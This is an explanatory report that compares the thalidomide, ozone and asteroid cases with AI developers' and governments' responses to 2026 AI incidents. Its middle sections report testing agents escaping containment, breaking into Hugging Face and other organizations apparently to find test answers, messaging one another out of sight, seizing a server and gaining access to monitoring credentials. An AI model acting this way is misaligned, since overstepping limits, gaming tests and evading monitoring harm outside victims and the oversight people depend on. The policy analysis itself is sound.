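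Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, responded with telephone calls, letters and visits, and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell about the nerve damage, then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

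Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but she did not discover that it caused birth defects. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a girl born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, whose father worked for the German manufacturer and had brought samples home to his pregnant wife. Doctors did not connect the drug to birth defects until nearly five years later. West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had at least 2,500 affected births, so similar use in America might have led to more than 8,000. This is far below the scale of a catastrophe, but it shows how much harm a single official with a veto can prevent.

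The veto covered sales but not trials. Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

Newspapers played little part in keeping thalidomide off the American market, but their coverage was important in strengthening drug regulation afterward. Hardly anyone outside the FDA knew of Kelsey's decision until July 1962, when Morton Mintz reported it in *The Washington Post*. Mintz got the story from the staff of Senator Estes Kefauver, whose bill to regulate drug companies had stalled. Congress passed a stronger bill within three months. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments ended automatic approval, so a drug now stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. They also required makers to prove that their drugs worked and researchers to obtain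 patients' consent.

Merrell never lost its interest in selling thalidomide, but it failed because the drug reviewer who had the power to stop it had no share in the profits. Reviewers also have a selfish reason to be cautious, since the public will blame them for a harmful drug but will seldom hear about patients who died waiting for a good one. This caution has a downside. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better, though other researchers dispute this.

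Luck helped too. Thalidomide was only the second application Kelsey received, so she had no backlog. A busier or more trusting reviewer might have let the sixty days run out.

### How DuPont came to support controls on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They described the following process:

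1. CFCs hardly break down in the lower atmosphere, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then attack another ozone molecule, and may destroy tens of thousands before it leaves the stratosphere.

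DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, organized the industry's opposition to controls and publicly denied that the evidence justified them (Smith 1998). In the mid-1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if anyone demonstrated a threat to health, which put the burden of proof on scientists. DuPont said in 1986 that it had thought there was time to wait because it expected ozone loss to be gradual and the research to be quick. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when other propellants were already available. But alternatives for refrigerators were expensive, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. Greenpeace's critical account, *Du Pont*, says the company suspended its research on substitutes once Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected the government to act.

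In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The following year DuPont called for worldwide limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's change of position to the political effect of the ozone hole, the threat of American regulation, and the company's commercial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement would create a market for more profitable chemicals that only a few companies could make.

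Suppose a company earns $30 million a year from CFCs and could earn $60 million from substitutes that cost customers three times as much. A ban would cost the company $30 million a year if it had no substitute ready, but once it had one, a worldwide ban would raise its earnings by $30 million a year, because customers would have nothing cheaper to buy. A ban in its own country alone would be less attractive, since foreign rivals could go on selling CFCs everywhere else. This reasoning fits DuPont's position in 1987, when it supported international limits but told Congress that no immediate crisis required the United States to act alone.

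Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels and then required cuts that would halve it by the end of the century. American officials had their own reason to sign, because government estimates suggested that preventing skin cancer was worth far more to Americans than the controls would cost. The negotiators acted before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

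DuPont was still unwilling to abandon CFCs altogether. When three senators challenged the company to honour its old promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4, 1988, that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. About three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, officials said the company changed its position because an international scientific team had just reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over populated parts of the United States and Europe.

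Profit alone does not explain the timing of DuPont's change of position well. The company's profits from CFCs were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, and DuPont faced strong competition to develop them. But the Montreal Protocol had already limited the future of CFCs, and observers considered DuPont the leader in the search for replacements. Accepting the science therefore cost the company much less than it would have in 1975. DuPont's change of position suggests that the protocol, which Wiener named as a possible exception to Olson's theory, served both the public and a powerful company.

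The company's contrasting behaviour over PFOA may also owe something to who held the evidence, because outside scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission.

### Whether the ozone treaty worked

The 1987 agreement was too weak to solve the problem, as Falkner (2005) points out, but governments strengthened it repeatedly in the following years. They could do so partly because the treaty made staying out or cheating less attractive. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says that governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, and that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

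Monitoring stations can detect the chemicals in the air, so nobody has to rely entirely on countries' own reports. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The monitoring still has gaps, and at the 2026 meeting governments could not agree on arrangements for new stations.

The UN publishes a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment, summarized in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment was due at the end of that year. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026)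 concludes that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products are slowing the recovery. The Montreal Protocol exempts these chemicals on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that the 2026 hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

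Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty, and the ozone layer will need most of a century to recover. A response this slow could be fatal if the danger developed faster. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, observed that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had happened to choose bromine compounds for the same uses, a catastrophic ozone hole could have appeared worldwide in the 1970s, before anyone knew how to recognize one.

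### The search for asteroids

The US government has spent decades looking for asteroids that could cause a global disaster, though none has done so in recorded history. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left scars larger than Earth, which alerted Congress and NASA to the danger. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to look for near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomy (2025) reports that astronomers then knew of about 200, or about 20% of the total. They have now found about 95% of roughly 1,000 such objects, and Brucker (2026) reports that none of them is a current threat.

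The search for asteroids greatly reduces the estimated risk of an impact. Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none is on course to hit, only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk, and the chance for the next century falls to about 1 in 120,000.

NASA's programme for near-Earth objects was cheap, with a budget of about $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014. Nobody profits from leaving asteroids undiscovered, while astronomers and spacecraft builders benefit from contracts to look for them. Disclosure is also easy to enforce, because observatories in other countries can check any asteroid's path.

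A government can fall far behind even on work that nobody opposes, such as finding smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of those more than 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city. By February 2026, NASA had located about 40% of an estimated 25,000, according to The Washington Times (2026). A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should find most of the rest. But NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that funding constraints had delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The inspector general expects the telescope to take 10 to 12 years to meet Congress's target, which NASA would then reach about two decades late.

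Asteroid deflection is further behind than detection. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, at a cost of about $325 million. No similar spacecraft is ready to launch. This record fits the theory that politicians neglect prevention because voters see no benefit from it, and lobbying cannot explain the neglect in this case.

### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

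Four conditions help explain these successes, though no case met all of them fully.

| Condition | Thalidomide | Ozone layer | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger | Only after harm abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Someone with a veto | Yes, the FDA | National governments, each over its own market | No producer to stop |
| Burden of proof on the producer | Yes, if a reviewer insisted | No | No producer |
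| Cheap alternative | Other sedatives | For aerosols at first, later for most uses | The search itself is cheap |

Who had the burden of proof greatly affected how quickly institutions acted. Kelsey could stop thalidomide before she knew of its worst effects, whereas critics of CFCs had to build a scientific case for more than a decade.

Advanced AI meets the first condition only in part. Testers can measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, but they have no instrument for measuring how likely its developers are to lose control of it. Outsiders also usually need a developer's cooperation to examine its most capable systems, as regulators needed DuPont's to learn about PFOA.

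Governments could create both a veto and a burden of proof by law. US drug companies must prove that a drug is safe before selling it, but as of October 2026, no federal law required AI developers to do the same before releasing a model. The thalidomide case suggests that a veto over sales would not be enough, because Merrell's tablets reached patients through trials. An AI system could likewise cause harm while its developer was still testing it or using it internally.

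The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Simpler AI systems can replace the most advanced ones for many tasks, but the abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones customers and armies want. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could stop selling them and stay in business. A company that sells little except advanced AI has no such option. It might still support strict rules if it had safety methods that its rivals lacked, much as DuPont supported a ban that favoured its substitutes. Outsiders would then need to check that the rules reduced the danger and did not merely exclude competitors.

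Geography also helped Kelsey. Her refusal protected Americans even though West Germany and Britain had allowed thalidomide, and other countries learned of the danger from the injuries there. A country that refused to approve a dangerous AI system would have no such protection if the system could spread or attack across borders. It would need other countries to refuse too, just as the ozone treaty relied on countries acting together. It would also need a way to detect any country that secretly went ahead.

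## What AI companies did when their systems acted without authorization

In 2026, AI agents that were still being tested broke into outside organizations' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had cases of unauthorized activity that year. None came close to a catastrophe, but they are the most direct evidence so far of how AI developers behave when their own products cause harm. Each company had to notice what its system had done, then decide whom to tell and whether to interrupt work its business depended on.

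### Who disclosed the incidents

In the most serious known case, in July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. At Anthropic, models that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked three real organizations. One of the models involved in those breaches, Claude Mythos 5, also took unauthorized actions online during a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents also caused an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

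| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Google | May | – | – | September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | August | September 10 | – | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
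| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: UK test | – | – | – | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Meta | – | – | – | August | Meta |

A dash marks a date that the accounts cited here do not give.

The quickest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The public learned of Anthropic's first breach more than three months after it happened. Google confirmed its own case after about four months, once *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

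Most of the delay at Anthropic came before the company discovered the breaches. It then began notifying the affected organizations within three days and told the public three days later. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realized it was involved and publicly admitted its role the next day, in a post whose title presented the two companies as partners in addressing the incident (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was slower to report the Medicare incident, which it discovered in August and reported to the Australian government between 10 and 40 days later.

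OpenAI's early account was also far from complete. On July 28 it said it had so far found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed login details on outside services. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that some models had only used internet access in unintended ways, and that the Hugging Face attack was still the worst case it had found. OpenAI was then searching about 50 petabytes of records, so its first count may have been low because it had barely begun to look, but outsiders had no way to correct it in any case.

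### The warnings OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, including several occasions on which its staff had noticed something wrong:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for software downloads, and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and decided that the test could continue.
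- On July 5, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the server, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' access, and the next day they told the software's maker about the flaw.
- On July 7, the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. On July 19 another alert led staff to investigate, and on July 20 they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Staff contacted Hugging Face, which recognized the credentials from its own investigation.

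OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time. On July 20 its staff blocked the test from running and began closing the routes the agents had used. Within five days it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Communication and decision-making had failed earlier. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen it in May. TEPCO's engineers had similar trouble getting their tsunami estimate to the people who could act on it, though there a senior manager did hear the warning and postponed a decision.

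OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The May warning was probably less clear at the time than it looks now. AI models often look for shortcuts in tests, and a team that stopped every time would seldom finish any. The July 7 decision is harder to excuse, because the company resumed the tests after only two days of repairs, even though it knew by then that its agents could take over one of its servers.

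OpenAI's products were better protected than its research. OpenAI monitored the internal activity it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use software tools. When it later ran its products' automatic review system on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Developers have a reason to turn off a model's refusals during a test, because they learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. That reason applies much less to alarms that alert staff to what the model is doing. Customers can switch to a competitor if a product misbehaves, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

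Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Someone who controls those sensors might be able to disable them, so one intrusion could have defeated both containment and monitoring, a common-cause failure. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards need to be independent of one another.

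OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They published 91 pages, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7–13. That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May, June and July 5 or the company's response after July 19. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the events that reflect most on its management.

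### How Anthropic found its breaches

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. It stopped all such tests the same day, when it found signs that Claude, its AI model, might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three breaches. Anthropic ran the test environment with an outside company, Irregular, and a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

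The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. If it had kept quiet, perhaps nobody would ever have found out. DuPont said nothing in a similar position over PFOA in drinking water, but Anthropic told the organizations and then the public. Anthropic had much less reason to stay silent, though, because admitting the breaches caused it some embarrassment, whereas DuPont risked enormous claims for damages. Silence would also have been risky in a week when people across the industry were asking whether other companies' agents had done the same.

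In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that the earliest breach had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The company's review supports the criticism of the delay, because staff found all three cases within about a day once they searched, and so could have found the first in April.

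Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had found no sign that the models would misbehave this severely. It has since added a test that recreates the conditions of the breaches, with a misconfigured environment and a task that the model cannot solve within the rules. This should help with similar failures. The company acknowledges that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult, and gives this as one reason it supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown across the industry.

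### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it paused | How long | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
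| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, and some training of unreleased models | Tests from July 23 to about August 31; training for several weeks | New rules on containment, monitoring and outside testers |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to October 1 | Simulated attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs |

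OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced the first pause. The company paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it planned to release, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines dangerous levels of capability, "Critical" means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the longer hold on the largest run.

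OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but its post gives no dollar amount. Its clearest figure is for monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. If a set of tests takes $10 million of computing, monitoring the agents would cost about $2 million more. This expense will probably reduce the company's profits for longer than a two-week pause would. Competition will also put more pressure on the company to cut it, because a rival that monitored its agents less closely could run more tests for the same money.

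On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met its threshold for Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It cited a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. An older model without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Outsiders took part in some of the testing, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. But OpenAI had written the threshold, measured its own model against it and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, while it was also rewriting the framework.

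On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month, it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The two statements may be consistent, since a company can interrupt risky training without thinking it must stop all work on its best models. When Anthropic resumed testing, it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, which took them away from building things to sell, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

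OpenAI's pause in September followed a new escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access despite the summer's security work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company said the exercise had not found a route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than that no such route exists.

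OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on October 1 and described the overhaul on October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood had reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

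In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what users had authorized it to do. No regulator had ordered the decision and no victim had complained, so it is among the best evidence that a company will stop itself. Commercial caution could also explain it, since businesses may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, whereas Merrell had no such substitute for thalidomide.

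### The promise Anthropic dropped

Months before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic had weakened its main promise to pause training. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set stricter safety standards for more capable models and committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the standards for them. However, it also allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In a 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

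Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap as a public plan for reaching some of its most important goals in security, safeguards, alignment (making AI behave as intended) and public policy. Missing these goals may embarrass the company but would not require it to pause.

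Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued with weaker protections, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also argued that governments had been slow to act and that no company acting alone could meet the strictest of Anthropic's old standards. This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model of a race.

The argument has some force if the company that stops is more careful than those that continue. But most developers probably believe that of themselves, and if they all reason this way, none will stop. The new condition is also hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead a company is and the company can always say that its lead is too small. Still, a weaker promise that Anthropic would keep may be worth more than a strong one that it would break under pressure. The company did pause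 some training that summer, although the old pledge no longer required it to.

OpenAI promises more broadly to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The statement contains no exception for competition, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient.

### Whether the companies restrained themselves

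These companies may have accepted delays and expense because they took the danger seriously, or they may have acted only after someone exposed them, and only as far as competition allowed.

For most of the summer, the order of events suggests that the companies were responding to exposure. OpenAI's first pause followed an attack that the victim had already made public. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's admission, and Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had reported it. But exposure doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) was published on July 20, the day before the company admitted its role in the attack. It describes how OpenAI had already paused internal access to a different kind of model, trained for long tasks, after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. The September pause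 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also began with the company's own findings, although by then it was under close scrutiny and an Alabama investigation had led to a subpoena.

Some of the restraint served the companies' own interests. Agents that can read 956 of OpenAI's secrets threaten OpenAI, so it would have had to secure its research systems even if it didn't care about Hugging Face. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI safety organization Fathom, who considers OpenAI's effort legitimate but also thinks more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay would be expensive, but so would a second scandal. Self-interest can lead a developer to take real precautions against dangers that threaten it as well as outsiders, but it gives less protection when almost all the harm would fall on other people.

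Axios also reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. OpenAI's two general pauses in training have so far lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic held back some of its work during part of the same summer, so neither company is likely to have lost much ground to the other.

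A problem that took longer to solve would be a harder test. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It can stop for two weeks and keep most of its lead. If making its next model safe took six months, it would fall three months behind and might lose customers, staff and investors. Under the terms Semafor describes, Anthropic's policy would not require such a long wait. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that models behave as intended. Either could make a company restart too soon, and the difficulty of verification could do so even if its executives wanted to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a company. These evaluators might notice a premature restart, but they could prevent one only if somebody had the power to act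 on their findings.

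## What governments have done about AI risk

If an outside evaluator found that an AI company had restarted risky work too soon, a government might be able to act on the finding. Governments can pass laws, open investigations and fine companies. But they have their own reasons to want powerful AI quickly, and in 2026 the US government relied mainly on the companies' promises.

### What the US government wants from AI

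The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, and its government hopes AI will bring economic growth, military strength and a lead over China. The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* describes AI as a source of productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that investment in AI data centres has already sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market. A president who slowed the industry would immediately lose some of that growth.

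On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump said he would never "stifle" AI and that the race with China has no second place. House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued the day before that if Congress over-regulated AI, "we'll lose the race to China", as The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports. The two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". A country that is behind has reason to keep going to catch up, so on this reasoning neither side ever has grounds to slow down.

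The armed forces are also customers of AI developers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified work. An elected government can reasonably object to a contractor setting limits on military policy, but the dispute showed other developers that they can lose a powerful customer over a safety restriction.

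Rivalry with China doesn't explain everything the administration did. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell some of its advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. When Huang resigned in November over a scandal, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated him 11 days later. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse the chip sales, although supporters argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. The lobbying that preceded the decision fits Stigler's account of how industries get what they want from politicians.

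### The White House accord

Also on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to take four steps:

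1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

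The accord carries no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies themselves will meet to agree on standards, so an auditor may check a company against rules that company helped write. The auditors' findings go to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires anyone to tell the public or the government.

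On December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

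The word "hire" strongly suggests that each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. Experimenters there assigned and paid the auditors centrally instead. The White House's AI task force might have done the same, since it had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The December timetable doesn't provide for central assignment or payment.

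The accord may still do some good. It commits rivals to the same basic steps, so a company doesn't fall behind the others by hiring an auditor. Promises with dates are easier for reporters and investors to check than vague ones, and the text allows that turning the steps into law may later make sense. But NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, the head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in the article that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

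The US government has been secretive about its AI safety reviews. In June Trump gave officials until August 1 to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and a White House official said they finished on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write laws on the subject. Unless it is public, outsiders can't judge whether passing a review means much.

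### The safety bill that one senator stopped

While the president was praising self-policing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety reviews. He requested unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected it to stay away until after the November elections.

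One senator's objection is weak evidence of what the whole Senate wanted. Unanimous consent is a shortcut for bills that nobody opposes, and senators sometimes request it for a bill they expect to be blocked, to put an opponent on record. The Republican leaders of Congress could have scheduled ordinary votes on AI safety but had not. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summarizes Johnson's position that day in its subheading as "steady hands" but no legislation. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. If the technology keeps changing faster than legislators can agree, they could make the same argument every year.

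### Laws that bind AI developers

Binding rules for the most capable models come from American states and the European Union. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who raise concerns.

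New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

These laws mainly help with detection and disclosure, and even there their definitions leave gaps. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the July attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The penalties are also small. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the law's heaviest duties. Such a fine would not have changed DuPont's calculation about PFOA. The law may work mainly by making companies publish their safety plans, because a company that breaks a public promise may face lawsuits and angry investors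 as well as a fine.

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

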